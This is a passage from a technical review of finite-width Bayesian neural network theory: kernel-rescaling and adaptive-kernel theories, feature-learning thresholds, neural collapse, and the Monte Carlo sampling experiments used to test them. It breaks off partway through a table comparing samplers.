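Barbier and colleagues compared the theory with Monte Carlo samples from the posterior for ReLU and tanh networks with 75 hidden units and 150 inputs. They started the sampler close to the teacher, so these runs test the predicted optimal error but not whether training can reach it from random weights. In separate experiments, whether practical algorithms reached the optimum depended on the teacher, particularly on whether its readout weights were discrete. Algorithms that fail can remain stuck at a worse solution, which the theory also predicts.

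Nguyen and Barbier (2026), in *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, derived a condition for recovering each feature, meaning the weight vector of one hidden unit. They consider one hidden layer and P much larger than N₀. The readout weights v_i satisfy Σ_i v_i² = 1, and the activation has no second-degree Hermite component, as is true of every odd function. The overlap q_i between the teacher's feature i and the student's is the value of q that maximises

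S_i g(q) + q + ln(1 − q),  S_i = (P/N₀) v_i²/R.

Here g(q) = E[φ(u)φ(v)] for standard Gaussian variables u and v with correlation q, and R is the Bayes-optimal test error on noisy labels. The first term measures how much alignment improves the fit, and the other two give the entropy lost through alignment. As in kernel regression, errors in the other features act as noise when the student estimates this one.

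For example, the cubic activation φ(u) = (u³ − 3u)/√6 gives g(q) = q³. The maximum stays at q = 0 until S_i reaches 1.456, where it jumps to q = 0.645. So the student learns nothing about a feature when S_i is below this threshold, but a substantial amount when S_i is just above it.

If all N readout weights are equal, v_i² = 1/N, and the number of examples needed to reach the threshold is proportional to N × N₀. If the weights are unequal, the student recovers the features with the largest v_i first, which can require far fewer examples, and the error falls in a series of steps. This early recovery is compatible with the linear reduction up to P ~ N^(3/2), because that theorem assumes Gaussian readout weights, among which no small group dominates.

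If v_i is proportional to i^(−β) with β > ½, the number k of recovered features grows as (P/N₀)^(1/(2β)), and the excess error is of order kN₀/P. With β = 1, the error falls as P^(−1/2) until the student has recovered all N features, and as 1/P after that. In a network with two hidden layers of widths N₁ and N₂, the student learns nothing until P is of order N₁N₀. It then learns the first layer and the strongest features of the second in a single jump.

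These formulas come from a non-rigorous cavity argument, which analyses one feature at a time in the presence of all the others. Nguyen and Barbier assume that different features of teacher and student barely overlap, and that each q_i takes nearly the same value across typical datasets. They prove the first assumption only for equal readout weights. Posterior sampling with N = 100 and N₀ = 200 agreed with the formulas, but the sampler again started with the recoverable features set to the teacher's.

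Nguyen and Barbier also trained students from scratch with Adam. With P = 2NN₀, or 40,000 examples, a student narrower than the teacher had a lower test error than a full-width student, because the wider one overfitted features that the data could not determine. Students with a width close to the predicted k followed the Bayes-optimal power laws, apart from a small gap at the weakest features. They leave open whether this gap is due to a computational barrier or to their training procedure.

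## Changes in the shape of the kernel

In a fully connected linear network with one output, finite width affects the predictions only by changing the kernel's scale, Q. Baglioni and colleagues extend this result to nonlinear networks by assuming that empirical kernels fluctuate like Wishart matrices. Q becomes a matrix when the network has several outputs, or when it uses its hidden units separately at each position of an image. Other theories track every entry of the P × P kernel, so they can describe what the hidden layers learn, but they require much more computation.

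### Several outputs

Suppose the network has one hidden layer and D outputs, each with its own readout vector. Given the hidden weights, the outputs are independent Gaussian processes with the same covariance, the empirical kernel C. Averaging over C makes them dependent, because they share hidden units.

Collect the outputs on the training inputs in a D × P matrix F, and let S be a matrix of Fourier variables of the same shape. Then

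E[exp(i Tr SᵀF)] = E[exp(−½ Tr SCSᵀ)].

If C is a Wishart matrix with N degrees of freedom and mean K, the average on the right is a determinant:

det(I + KSᵀS/N)^(−N/2) = det(I + SKSᵀ/N)^(−N/2).

The equality holds because det(I + AB) = det(I + BA) for any two matrices of matching shapes. It replaces a P × P determinant with a D × D one. The second form is also the average of exp(−½ Tr QSKSᵀ) over the D × D Wishart matrix

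Q = (1/N) Σ_i z_i z_iᵀ,

where each z_i has D independent standard Gaussian components. Given Q, the outputs are therefore Gaussian, with covariance

Cov(f_a(x), f_b(x′)) = Q_ab K(x, x′).

For D = 1, Q is the chi-squared variable of the single-output theory. For linear units, C is exactly a Wishart matrix, so the formula is exact at any width. In this case, σ²Q_ab is the overlap of readout vectors a and b, divided by N. For nonlinear units, the Wishart form of C is an assumption.

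To find the effect of the labels at T = 0, put them in a D × P matrix Y and define R = YK⁻¹Yᵀ/P, the matrix version of r. To leading order, the logarithm of the posterior density of Q is

−(N/2)(Tr Q − ln det Q) − (P/2)(ln det Q + Tr Q⁻¹R),

and its maximum satisfies

Q² − (1 − α)Q − αR = 0.

Q thus has the same eigenvectors as R, and each eigenvalue of Q solves the single-output equation with r replaced by the corresponding eigenvalue of R. For example, if two outputs have opposing labels, R might be 1.1 on the diagonal and −0.9 off it. Its eigenvalues are then 0.2 for the sum of the outputs and 2 for their difference. At α = 0.5, the corresponding eigenvalues of Q are 0.65 and 1.28, so Q is 0.97 on the diagonal and −0.31 off it. Because the off-diagonal entries are negative, a posterior draw that is too high on one output tends to be too low on the other.

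At zero temperature, Q still cancels out of the mean prediction, which is k₀ᵀK⁻¹y_a for output a. At positive temperature, a combination of outputs with eigenvalue Q_i has ridge T/Q_i. With the eigenvalues above, the ridge for the sum would be about twice the ridge for the difference.

In deeper networks, each layer contributes its own D × D Wishart matrix, and Q is a product built from all of them. Bassetti and colleagues prove that this mixture is exact for linear networks of any depth if every hidden layer has more than D units. With squared loss, the posterior is also a mixture of Gaussians.

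### Positions in an image

A convolutional layer applies the same small filters at every position of an image. Let N now be the number of filters, or channels, and let the readout have a separate weight for each channel at each of p positions. For one hidden layer, the same calculation gives the output covariance

(1/p) Σ_ij Q_ij K_ij(x, x′),

where K_ij compares the patch at position i of x with the patch at position j of x′. In the infinite-width limit Q becomes the identity matrix and only the terms with i = j survive. An infinitely wide network with this readout therefore compares patches only if they are in the same place.

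Suppose a convolutional network with linear units and σ² = 1 receives two images, each with two patches. The first has a pattern on the left and a blank on the right, and the second has the same pattern on the right and a blank on the left. At infinite width the kernel between them is zero, so a label for the first image does not affect the prediction for the second. If training has moved Q₁₂ to 0.3 while the diagonal of Q stays at 1, a target of 1 for the first image leads to a prediction of 0.3 for the second, even at T = 0. Finite width can therefore change the bias of a convolutional network, but not that of a fully connected linear network at zero temperature.

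Bassetti and colleagues prove an exact formula for deep linear convolutional networks. It applies to one-dimensional filters that move one step at a time around a periodic input, with more channels than positions in every layer. Baglioni and colleagues extend the idea to deep nonlinear networks using two approximations. They use the Wishart ansatz, and they treat the nonlinearity as multiplying each kernel entry by a fixed gain calculated at infinite width.

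Q needs a row for every path through the network, because two paths can start at the same first-layer position and pass through different positions in higher layers, where they pick up different gains. For example, if a 2 × 2 filter maps a 3 × 3 grid to a 2 × 2 grid, sixteen paths start from nine positions.

### Gated linear networks

Li and Sompolinsky extended their theory of linear networks in *Globally Gated Deep Linear Networks* (2022). A gate g_m(x) is a fixed function of the input that multiplies a set of weights, and all units in a layer share the same M gates. With one linear hidden layer and gates on the readout, the output covariance given Q is

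(1/M) Σ_mm′ Q_mm′ g_m(x) g_m′(x′) K(x, x′).

The network computes a nonlinear function of x, but training does not change the gates, so the output remains linear in each weight matrix and the formula is exact. For deeper gated networks, Li and Sompolinsky's equations are exact in the proportional limit.

Suppose one gate is open in one half of the input space and a second gate is open in the other half. At infinite width, the kernel between the two halves is zero, and the network fits a linear function in each half independently. At finite width, a positive Q₁₂ lets the network use examples from each half to fit the other, which helps if the two functions are similar. A negative Q₁₂ helps in the same way if the functions have opposite signs.

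Adding layers to a deep gated network flattens the kernel, which makes inputs nearly indistinguishable. Li and Sompolinsky find that changes in the kernel's shape slow this flattening. In one example, the finite networks had a smaller bias than the infinite-width limit, although both did best with two hidden layers.

| Network | Entries of Q refer to | Can Q change the mean at T = 0? | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
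| Fully connected, D outputs | Pairs of outputs | No | Exact for linear units, ansatz for nonlinear ones |
| Convolutional | Pairs of positions or paths | Yes | Exact for linear units, ansatz and fixed gains for nonlinear ones |
| Gated linear | Pairs of gates | Yes | Exact |

### Tests on FashionMNIST

Baglioni and colleagues tested the matrix versions on FashionMNIST, a set of 28 × 28-pixel greyscale images of clothing in ten classes. They used 500 training images and 2,000 test images, and sampled the posterior at T = 0.1.

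The fully connected networks had ten outputs and 250 erf units per layer, which gives a load of 2. With squared loss, training and test errors both fell as depth increased from one to five layers. The predicted test error stayed within 5% of the sampled error, but in the deeper networks the predicted training loss differed slightly and systematically from the sampled loss.

Depth had a different effect with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. As depth increased, training accuracy rose from 93% to over 99%, while test accuracy fell from 75% to 73.5%. The theory reproduces both trends, but the integral over the outputs is no longer Gaussian, so Baglioni and colleagues made a further approximation by fitting a Gaussian around the most probable outputs. Replacing this step with numerical sampling at a depth of four changed the result by less than 1%.

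The convolutional experiments varied the number of channels in two networks trained with squared loss to tell pullovers from coats. One network had three layers of ReLU units and averaged over positions before the readout, and the other had four layers of erf units. With fewer channels, both reached a lower training loss but a higher test error.

Predictions on individual images provide a stricter test than the average error. At 125 channels (a load of 4), the mean predictions on 400 test images differed appreciably from their infinite-width values. The theory reproduced much of this shift image by image, along with the increase in variance. A scalar Q would leave the means unchanged at zero temperature, so the agreement is good evidence that the matrix captures a real change in the kernel's shape.

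The theory was less accurate for convolutional classifiers with ten outputs. For a three-layer erf network, it correctly predicted a shallow maximum in test accuracy at an intermediate number of channels, but it overestimated many of the changes in the mean outputs. For a ReLU network, it underestimated both training and test accuracy, largely because it overestimated the changes in variance.

The theory has sources of error besides the ansatz. In a linear convolutional classifier the kernels are exactly Wishart, yet the sampled variances changed more than the theory predicted. Baglioni and colleagues attribute this to the saddle-point step. The network has 756 order parameters and only 500 training images, so fluctuations in those parameters are not negligible. With many outputs and positions, the matrix theory is also less simple than the scalar theory.

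### The effective and the empirical kernel

The rescaled kernel QK is an effective kernel, meaning that substituting it for K in the Gaussian-process formulas gives the distribution of the outputs. Recording the hidden activations and computing their overlaps gives the empirical kernel C instead. The two kernels coincide only in the infinite-width limit with standard scaling.

In a linear network, averaging over C and averaging over Q give the same distribution of outputs. Training adds a term proportional to yyᵀ to the average of C but changes the effective kernel only through Q.

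At T = 0 it is easy to check that these descriptions agree about the mean prediction. Let the average empirical kernel on the training inputs be K + c yyᵀ, leaving out a factor close to 1 in front of K. The network also fits a function with mean m(x₀) at the test input, so the average overlaps between x₀ and the training inputs become k₀ + c m(x₀)y. Since m(x₀) = k₀ᵀK⁻¹y, inserting both into the predictor gives

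(k₀ + c m(x₀)y)ᵀ (K + c yyᵀ)⁻¹ y = m(x₀).

With two classes labelled ±1, the term c yyᵀ divides the kernel matrix into visible blocks, positive within a class and negative between classes, but the mean prediction does not depend on c.

### A mean-field experiment

Mean-field scaling makes the blocks much stronger, so it is a harder test of the rescaled kernel. Baglioni and colleagues trained ReLU networks with L = 4 on P = 1,000 grey CIFAR-10 images of cars and planes, using both standard and mean-field scaling. They lowered the temperature in proportion to 1/N for the mean-field networks, because the narrower prior would otherwise have outweighed the data.

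At N = 4,000, the empirical kernel of the last hidden layer had a clear block for each class. The effective kernel had no such blocks because it is the NNGP kernel multiplied by a scalar. Mean-field scaling had divided the prior kernel by 4,000, and the labels had raised Q to 238.5. The effective kernel still predicted the test error well under both scalings.

The mean-field networks had a substantially lower test error than the standard networks, almost entirely because their variance was lower. The squared bias was similar in both. Averaging the predictions of many posterior draws would therefore remove most of the mean-field networks' advantage on this task.

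Sampling was difficult in some of these runs. At N = 2,500, two mean-field simulations with different starting points still disagreed after eight million steps. Most predictions on individual test images were close to the theory, but a small group deviated more. Baglioni and colleagues saw the same pattern in runs that were closer to convergence. These deviations may reflect changes that a scalar cannot represent. Baglioni and colleagues also leave open whether the bias changes more on other tasks.

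### Equations for the whole kernel

Adaptive-kernel theories treat all the entries of C as order parameters. Helias and colleagues credit Seroussi and co-authors with pioneering this approach. Its basic equations follow from the competition between prior and labels. For one hidden layer, the prior probability of C falls off as exp(−Nγ(C)), so the most probable C after training minimises

Nγ(C) + ½ yᵀGy − ½ ln det G,  with G = (C + TI)⁻¹.

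Setting the derivative with respect to C to zero gives two coupled equations:

C = σ²⟨φ(h)φ(h)ᵀ⟩_B,

B = ½ G(yyᵀ − C − TI)G.

Here h holds the values of one hidden unit on the P training inputs, and the average in the first equation weights each h by

exp(−½ hᵀK₀⁻¹h + (σ²/N) φ(h)ᵀBφ(h)).

The matrix B compares the labels with the covariance that the current kernel assigns to them. Where the labels are larger than the kernel predicts, B is positive and favours hidden units whose activity matches the pattern of those labels.

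Deeper networks need a pair C_ℓ and B_ℓ for every layer. Gawade, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks*, use equations that Fischer and co-authors had derived earlier. The kernels C_ℓ follow from the inputs upward and the matrices B_ℓ from the labels downward, and the two sets have to agree. For linear units without biases the averages are Gaussian, and the equations close:

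C_ℓ = σ²C_(ℓ−1)M_ℓ,  B_(ℓ−1) = σ²M_ℓB_ℓ,

M_ℓ = (I − (2σ²/N) B_ℓC_(ℓ−1))⁻¹.

For nonlinear units, φ appears in the exponent and the average generally has no closed form. Gawade and colleagues expand to first order in B for erf networks. Seroussi, Naveh and Ringel instead approximate the inputs to the hidden units as Gaussian, with a covariance that adapts to the data. Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan treat both the posterior and gradient descent under mean-field scaling, where, as the width goes to infinity, the kernels converge to fixed values that depend on the labels. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky make the readout weights even weaker, so that these weights also converge to fixed values.

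### When the most probable kernel is accurate

The linear case also shows when it is safe to replace C with its most probable value. With one hidden layer and T = 0, the equations above have the solution

C ≈ K + yyᵀ/(Nq),  q = ½[1 + √(1 + 4αr)].

The correct result in the proportional limit has the same form, but with

q = ½[1 − α + √((1 − α)² + 4αr)].

For α = 0.5 and r = 1, the values of q are 1.37 and 1, so the approximate label term is 27% too small. C has about P²/2 independent entries, and their combined fluctuations remain important when P grows in proportion to N.

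Under mean-field scaling, the prior kernel is N times smaller and r is N times larger. Both expressions for q then approach √(αr), so the discrepancy disappears. In *From Kernels to Features*, Rubin, Fischer and colleagues (2025) reach the same conclusion with a more general calculation that also covers nonlinear networks with one hidden layer. They find that the saddle point is sufficient under mean-field scaling, while standard scaling needs correction terms for fluctuations.

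Rubin and colleagues use the training residuals as order parameters, which reduces the number of unknowns from about P²/2 to P. Their theory also explains how a directional change of the kernel can look like a change of scale. Let f̄ be the mean output on the training inputs and j = (y − f̄)/T the scaled residual. Under mean-field scaling, B is approximately ½jjᵀ, and for linear units the adapted kernel is

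C = K + Kj(Kj)ᵀ/(N − jᵀKj).

The second term changes the kernel in only one direction. But the mean output is f̄ = Cj, and multiplying out gives

Cj = QKj,  Q = 1/(1 − jᵀKj/N).

The mean output depends on the kernel only in the direction j, where the change is equivalent to multiplying the kernel by Q, so the scalar theory and the adaptive theory give the same mean output for a linear network.

### Predictions that a scalar cannot make

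The rescaling and adaptive theories disagree about the covariance between outputs, even in linear networks. Rubin and colleagues find that under mean-field scaling this covariance adapts to the directions relevant to the task, which the adaptive theory captures but the rescaling theory does not. The exact mixture for linear networks contains an effect of this kind, because Q varies slightly between posterior draws and, at positive temperature, a change in Q moves the predictions on all inputs together. A rescaling theory loses this joint movement when it replaces the distribution of Q with its peak.

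In nonlinear networks, the mean predictions also differ. Rubin and colleagues report that their theory correctly predicts a change in sample complexity, which is how the number of examples needed for a task grows with problem size. A scalar Q cannot change the mean predictor in this way, because it can at most adjust the ridge. Rubin and colleagues also cite earlier adaptive theories of grokking, in which a network begins to generalise long after it has fitted its training data.

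A scalar also does not describe how the classes separate inside the network. In trained classifiers, the features of examples from the same class draw together while the class means stay apart, a process called neural collapse. Let V_ℓ be the ratio of the variance within classes to the variance between classes in layer ℓ. Multiplying the layer's kernel by a scalar does not change V_ℓ.

Gawade and colleagues calculate V_ℓ for deep linear networks with D classes of n examples each. They assume that the input kernel treats all classes alike, and likewise all examples within a class. At low temperature they find

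V_ℓ = V₀ (t_W/t_B)^ℓ,  t_W = 1 − D/N,  t_B = 1 + (ω − D)/N,

where ω is n divided by the eigenvalue of the last layer's kernel for differences between classes. Over L layers the ratio falls by a factor of about exp(−ωL/N). Since ω depends on the kernel that training produces, it has to be found self-consistently. For D = 5, N = 256 and L = 16, if ω would be 16 without feature learning, the self-consistent value is about 11 and the ratio V_ℓ halves from input to last layer.

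To test the formula, Gawade and colleagues used noisy gradient descent to train networks with 16 layers of 256 linear units on four Gaussian classes. V_ℓ fell more slowly in the first few layers, then by the predicted factor per layer. In an erf network with three hidden layers, the first-order equations predicted the direction of change correctly, but the trained networks collapsed more strongly than predicted in the deeper layers. The formula therefore works well where the equations close, but the expansion for nonlinear units is only qualitatively accurate at this depth.

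The theory of van Meegen and Sompolinsky describes another kind of structure, discrete or sparse codes in the hidden units. Baglioni and colleagues note that these codes can develop when the readout weights are very weak, and that their form depends on the nonlinearity.

### Cost and accuracy

For P = 1,000 and L = 4, the matrices C_ℓ and B_ℓ in the adaptive equations contain about 4 million independent entries, roughly as many as the 3.8 million weights in a network with 784 inputs and four hidden layers of 1,000 units. The scalar theory has four unknowns, or one if all the layers have the same width. Baglioni and colleagues could therefore study networks with ten hidden layers. By their count, earlier work on adaptive kernels used only two to four. They see promise in a newer proposal by Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel to simplify the matrix equations with a lower-dimensional ansatz.

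Baglioni and colleagues argue that adaptive theories should be compared with the rescaled kernel as well as the NNGP kernel. In their experiments on fully connected networks, rescaling the kernel by a scalar accounts for most of the difference between finite and infinite width, so beating the infinite-width prediction is weak evidence for directional learning. Rubin and colleagues partly agree. They call the rescaling theory impressively accurate even under mean-field scaling, and acknowledge that adaptive theories require much more computation while giving comparable predictions of the loss.

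For the average error of a fully connected network with P comparable to N, the theory that takes less computation is therefore the better first choice. The adaptive equations are still needed for questions about hidden representations, or about tasks that a network learns from far fewer examples than its NNGP kernel would need. Baglioni and colleagues expect such high-dimensional adaptation to become important in fully connected networks once P grows faster than N, as in the teacher-student problems where hidden units specialise at P of order N².

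## Sampling tests of fully connected nonlinear networks

Three approximations lead to the same recipe for a fully connected nonlinear network with one output. The recipe replaces the linear kernel with the nonlinear network's NNGP kernel K in the linear theory's equation for Q, then uses QK in the Gaussian-process formulas. Li and Sompolinsky proposed this substitution for ReLU networks because ReLU(γh) = γ ReLU(h) for any γ > 0, so rescaling one layer's kernel rescales the next by the same factor, as in a linear network. For one hidden layer of erf or other odd units, an informal Gaussian-equivalence argument leads to an effective action, a function whose minimum gives the most probable Q. The Wishart ansatz extends the recipe to any depth and nonlinearity. None of the three approximations comes with a proof of its accuracy, so the evidence for them comes from simulations that sample finite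 networks from the posterior.

### Sampling the posterior

Testing the theory requires the posterior averages of the training and test errors. For a network with hundreds of thousands of weights, these averages are integrals that nobody can compute directly. Markov chain Monte Carlo estimates them by averaging the errors over a long sequence of networks. Each network is a random modification of the one before, and the modification rule ensures that the long-run distribution of the sequence is the posterior.

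In Langevin sampling the rule is

θ_(t+1) = θ_t − η ∇[ℒ + T|θ|²/2σ²] + √(2Tη) ε_t,

where η is the step size and ε_t is a vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers. This is gradient descent with weight decay and added noise, and the temperature sets the strength of both additions.

A single direction in weight space shows what can go wrong. Suppose that the bracket equals ½kθ² along this direction. The posterior variance is then T/k, but the iteration settles at the variance

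T / [k(1 − ηk/2)].

With η = 0.001, this is 5% too large for k = 100, and the iteration diverges for k above 2,000. For small steps, the bias is proportional to η.

The chain also needs about 1/(ηk) steps to decorrelate from an earlier position, where k is the curvature. In a direction that does not affect the training loss, only the prior contributes curvature, so k = T/σ². At η = 0.001, decorrelation then takes about 10,000 steps for T = 0.1 and σ² = 1, and 200,000 steps for T = 0.01 and σ² = 2. Sampling is therefore hardest at low temperatures, where the theory is simplest.

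Hamiltonian Monte Carlo explores the posterior faster. It gives each weight a momentum, simulates frictionless motion for a while, and then removes the step-size bias by accepting or rejecting the end point with a probability that exactly preserves the posterior. A popular version, the No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS), sets the length of each path automatically by stopping when it starts to double back.

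### Checking for convergence

Theoretical guarantees on convergence times become uninformative above roughly 100 dimensions, so evidence that a chain has converged is always indirect. Baglioni and colleagues combined several checks in their 2026 experiments.

They discarded the early part of each run, called the burn-in, because it still reflects the starting weights. To estimate statistical errors, they used blocking, dividing the rest of the run into blocks and computing the standard error from the block averages. Short blocks underestimate the error because neighbouring blocks are correlated. As the blocks get longer, the estimate rises, then levels off once the blocks are effectively independent. A run of ten million steps with an autocorrelation time of 200,000 steps contains only about 25 independent samples.

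To check for step-size bias, they halved η in some runs and found the same averages within statistical error. They also ran pairs of chains from different random weights and calculated the Gelman–Rubin statistic R̂, which compares variation between chains with variation within them and is near 1 when the chains agree.

One pair of Langevin runs passed all these checks. It used a ReLU network with five hidden layers of 200 units and 500 CIFAR-10 images at T = 0.01. The blocking estimates levelled off at blocks of about 500,000 steps, and R̂ was close to 1. The two chains agreed on the mean and spread of the prediction for individual test images, and both matched the theory. By contrast, the mean-field runs that still disagreed after eight million steps had blocking estimates that never levelled off and R̂ ≈ 1.4. For two chains, this R̂ means that their averages differ by more than one standard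 deviation of the fluctuations within each chain.

### Posterior samples and trained networks

Agreement with posterior samples shows that a formula describes the posterior. It is weaker evidence that the formula describes ordinary training, because gradient descent on all layers leads to the NTK predictor rather than the NNGP predictor, even at infinite width.

On real data the difference in accuracy may be small, as it was between NNGP regression and gradient-trained networks in the experiment by Lee, Bahri and colleagues. However, they tuned the kernel and the networks separately, so they compared each method's best results rather than predictions at the same settings.

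At finite width, the evidence is mostly about trends. Li and Sompolinsky's early-stopping experiments matched the posterior's dependence on width only qualitatively. Baglioni and colleagues cite several other studies in which low-temperature posteriors and gradient descent gave similar results.

A successful posterior test also does not establish how width changes the error of gradient-trained networks. At low temperature, a scalar Q mainly affects the variance of the predictions. Under the posterior, this variance is the spread between networks drawn at temperature T, but for gradient descent it is the spread between runs with different initial weights. The equation for Q does not predict the spread between runs.

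### The first ReLU tests

Li and Sompolinsky first tested networks with one hidden layer, both on labels from a noisy linear teacher and on a two-digit MNIST task. The theory predicts, as it does for linear networks, that widening the network lowers the error when σ is small and raises it when σ is large. The simulations closely matched both predictions, even in networks with only about a tenth as many hidden units as training examples. The squared bias stayed constant as the width changed, as the formula requires at zero temperature.

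They also measured the order parameter itself. For networks with α < 1, the theory implies

Q = yᵀK⁻¹y / ⟨yᵀC⁻¹y⟩,

where C is the empirical kernel of the hidden layer and the average is over the posterior. The sampled ratio changed with width as predicted. This is a more direct test than the error curves because it checks the quantity that the equation determines.

The substitution remained accurate when the number of examples P exceeded N₀, where a ReLU network can fit generic examples exactly but a linear network cannot.

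The theory broke down when the network had barely enough weights to fit the data. A network with one hidden layer has roughly N × N₀ weights, so exact fitting becomes impossible when N falls to about P/N₀. Li and Sompolinsky reduced N₀ to raise this threshold to widths they could test. The simulated test error then had a double-descent peak near the threshold, but the predicted error had no peak because it changes monotonically with width. The theory was accurate only at widths well above the peak, where it was also much closer to the simulations than the infinite-width limit. Most image experiments are far from this threshold, which lies between one and two hidden units for 784 inputs and 1,000 examples.

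The theory agreed reasonably well with simulations of networks with one to about five hidden layers, on both the teacher task and MNIST, but failed for deeper networks. Li and Sompolinsky had reason to expect this failure, because the infinite-width ReLU kernel makes all inputs nearly indistinguishable as depth increases, and multiplying the kernel by a number cannot restore the lost differences. A finite network may preserve some of these differences by changing the shape of its kernel. Its outputs may also depend on statistics that no kernel contains, such as correlations among four activations.

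### One hidden layer at several temperatures

In *Predictive power of a Bayesian effective action*, Baglioni, Pacelli and colleagues (2024) tested the one-layer theory more systematically. They sampled erf networks with Langevin dynamics on two regression tasks, one based on 784-pixel MNIST images and the other on 1,024-pixel greyscale CIFAR-10 images. They handled burn-in, autocorrelation and step-size errors with statistical methods used in simulations of gauge theories in particle physics.

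In one experiment they increased N and P together, keeping α = 1/4, and in another they kept P = 1,000 and varied only the width. They ran each experiment at three temperatures. The learning curve from the first experiment has no counterpart in the infinite-width limit, where α is zero. In both experiments, the predicted test errors agreed closely with the samples, apart from small deviations in the narrowest networks, which are unsurprising because the theory assumes that N and P are large.

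At fixed P, finite networks had lower error than the infinite-width kernel on MNIST and higher error on CIFAR-10, and the error approached the kernel's value as width grew. In the zero-temperature formula, whether a finite network does better or worse depends on whether r = yᵀK⁻¹y/P is below or above 1. The theory thus accounts for a difference between tasks that a correction depending only on width could not explain.

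Lowering the temperature always reduced the error on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, the error curves for T = 0.03 and T = 0.1 crossed, so the better temperature depended on the width, as the theory predicted. The lowest error on CIFAR-10 occurred at a positive temperature, so fitting the training labels exactly was not the best choice.

Baglioni and colleagues also varied the prior variance of the readout weights at T = 0.1, for three widths. Smaller variances gave lower test errors, and the differences between widths gradually disappeared. The zero-temperature formula suggests that this happens because the predictive variance shrinks. Dividing the readout variance by a large factor c multiplies r by c but Q only by about √c, so the predictive variance falls by a factor of about √c. This leaves the squared bias, which does not depend on width.

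### Tests with up to ten hidden layers

The 2026 experiments by Baglioni and colleagues extended the tests to deep networks with a single output. The networks had up to ten layers, with 200 units in every hidden layer, and were trained on up to 500 examples, giving a load of up to 2.5. The main runs used T = 0.1. The prior variance was 1 for erf networks and 2 for ReLU networks, where the value of 2 stops the diagonal of the NNGP kernel from shrinking with depth.

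The tests used three tasks: telling 0s from 1s in MNIST, telling cars from planes in greyscale CIFAR-10, and learning a noise-free linear function of 300 Gaussian inputs. The last task is simple for linear regression but does not match the prior of a nonlinear network. Each measurement used about ten million samples, and the Langevin results were checked against NUTS runs.

To summarise the agreement, Baglioni and colleagues defined

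R² = 1 − Σ_i [(E_i^theory − E_i^sampled)/E_i^sampled]² / Σ_i [(E_i^∞ − E_i^sampled)/E_i^sampled]².

Here E_i is the training or test error for one combination of dataset, P and L, and E_i^∞ is its infinite-width prediction. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means that the theory does no better than the infinite-width limit. In this mean-square sense, R² is the share of the finite-width effect that the theory explains. The averages over the three datasets were:

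| Activation | R², training error | R², test error |
|---|---|---|
| Erf | 0.990 | 0.953 |
| ReLU | 0.978 | 0.970 |

An R² of 0.953 leaves 4.7% of the squared discrepancy unexplained, or about 22% of the discrepancy itself. If the infinite-width prediction is typically off by 50%, for example, the theory is typically off by about 11%.

R² gives most weight to settings where the infinite-width limit fails badly. Suppose the limit is wrong by 10% in one setting and by 100% in another, while the theory is wrong by 10% in both. R² is then 0.98, even though the theory is no more accurate than the limit in the first setting. Individual curves can therefore have visible errors even when R² is high. R² also does not compare the theory with other finite-width theories.

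Agreement on the test error was good for image data as well as artificial data. The Gaussian task gave the lowest scores, 0.905 for erf networks and 0.914 for ReLU networks. Erf networks scored 0.999 on MNIST and 0.955 on CIFAR-10. For ReLU networks, the averages in the table imply a mean of about 0.998 on the two image tasks.

Baglioni and colleagues also constructed a dataset for which the ansatz is wrong along the label vector. The overlap between any two different inputs was half the overlap of an input with itself, and every label was 1. In an erf network, a hidden unit's average activity over these inputs lies between −1 and 1 and depends almost entirely on one Gaussian variable. Along the label vector, the empirical kernel can therefore be at most about 4.6 times its mean, whereas a Wishart matrix has no upper limit.

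The theory nevertheless matched the sampled errors for P = 500, both when the width of a single hidden layer varied and when the depth varied at N = 1,500. This is because the kernel has an eigenvalue of order P in this direction, so the network can produce the labels very easily. The direction contributes only a term of order ln P to ln Z, while the others together contribute a term of order P. The ansatz needs to be accurate only for the directions that dominate the partition function.

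### Curves that cross the infinite-width prediction

On Gaussian data, the test error of ReLU networks crossed the infinite-width prediction at about L = 3 for two intermediate training-set sizes. The sampled errors followed the theory through the crossing. Baglioni and colleagues take this as evidence that finite-width effects are more than a small correction. They write the first-order correction to an error E as

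E(L) = E^∞(L) + αL E₁,

with a constant E₁. At fixed α, the correction then has the same sign at every depth and grows in proportion to L. Its curve can never cross the infinite-width curve, so a correction of this form cannot account for the data.

The argument depends on E₁ being constant. If the coefficient can change with depth, it can also change sign. For the zero-temperature theory, the first-order expansion is

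Q ≈ 1 − αL(1 − r),

and r depends on L through the NNGP kernel. The correction vanishes at a depth where r = 1 and can have opposite signs on either side. Crossing curves therefore exclude a constant first-order coefficient, but not every expansion to first order.

The size of the effect is a stronger objection to the expansion. For α = 1, L = 5 and r = 0.2, the first-order formula gives Q = −3, which would mean a negative variance, while the full equation gives Q = 0.26. αL reaches 25 in the experiments, so there is no reason to expect the first term of a series in αL to be enough.

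### Gradual drift at high load

On Gaussian data at α = 2.5, the theory becomes less accurate for ReLU networks beyond three layers, and the deviation grows smoothly with depth. Erf networks show a similar drift, but the predicted test error is off by at most 5–8%. Agreement remains very good with one hidden layer at the same load, so high load alone does not cause the deviation. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, ReLU networks at α = 2.5 and T = 0.1 still followed the theory beyond three layers.

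Baglioni and colleagues compare the drift with the theorem of Camilli and colleagues on random teachers. The proof of that theorem removes one layer at a time and adds an error at each step. Baglioni and colleagues expect deviations from the ansatz to accumulate in a similar way, and suggest that the same drift might appear for images in still deeper networks.

They suggest three possible causes. The ansatz may assign the wrong probability to unusual values of Q. Finite-size errors may add up across layers. The kernel may also fluctuate differently in different directions, which a single number cannot represent.

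The equation for Q gives some reason to doubt the first explanation. Suppose the ansatz overestimates the penalty for moving Q away from 1 by a factor of two. At zero temperature with α = 2.5 and r = 0.2, correcting this would lower Q by 16% for one hidden layer but by only 5% for five, because Q is already close to r in the deeper network. Such an error would therefore matter less with depth, whereas the observed drift gets worse. The calculation is only suggestive, since the experiments used a positive temperature and the error need not be the same in every layer.

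### Sudden drops from six layers

The other failure appeared abruptly with increasing depth, when Baglioni and colleagues sampled ReLU networks on the CIFAR-10 task at α = 2.5 and the lower temperature T = 0.01. Up to five hidden layers, the training and test errors changed smoothly with depth and agreed with the theory. From six layers on, both errors dropped suddenly to much lower values, below the theoretical curves, which remained smooth.

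Four samplers that explore the weights in different ways gave the same result:

| Sampler | How it proposes new weights | Step-size bias |
|---|---|---|
| Langevin | Follows the gradient with added noise | Yes |
| Metropolis-adjusted Langevin | Same, then accepts or rejects | No |
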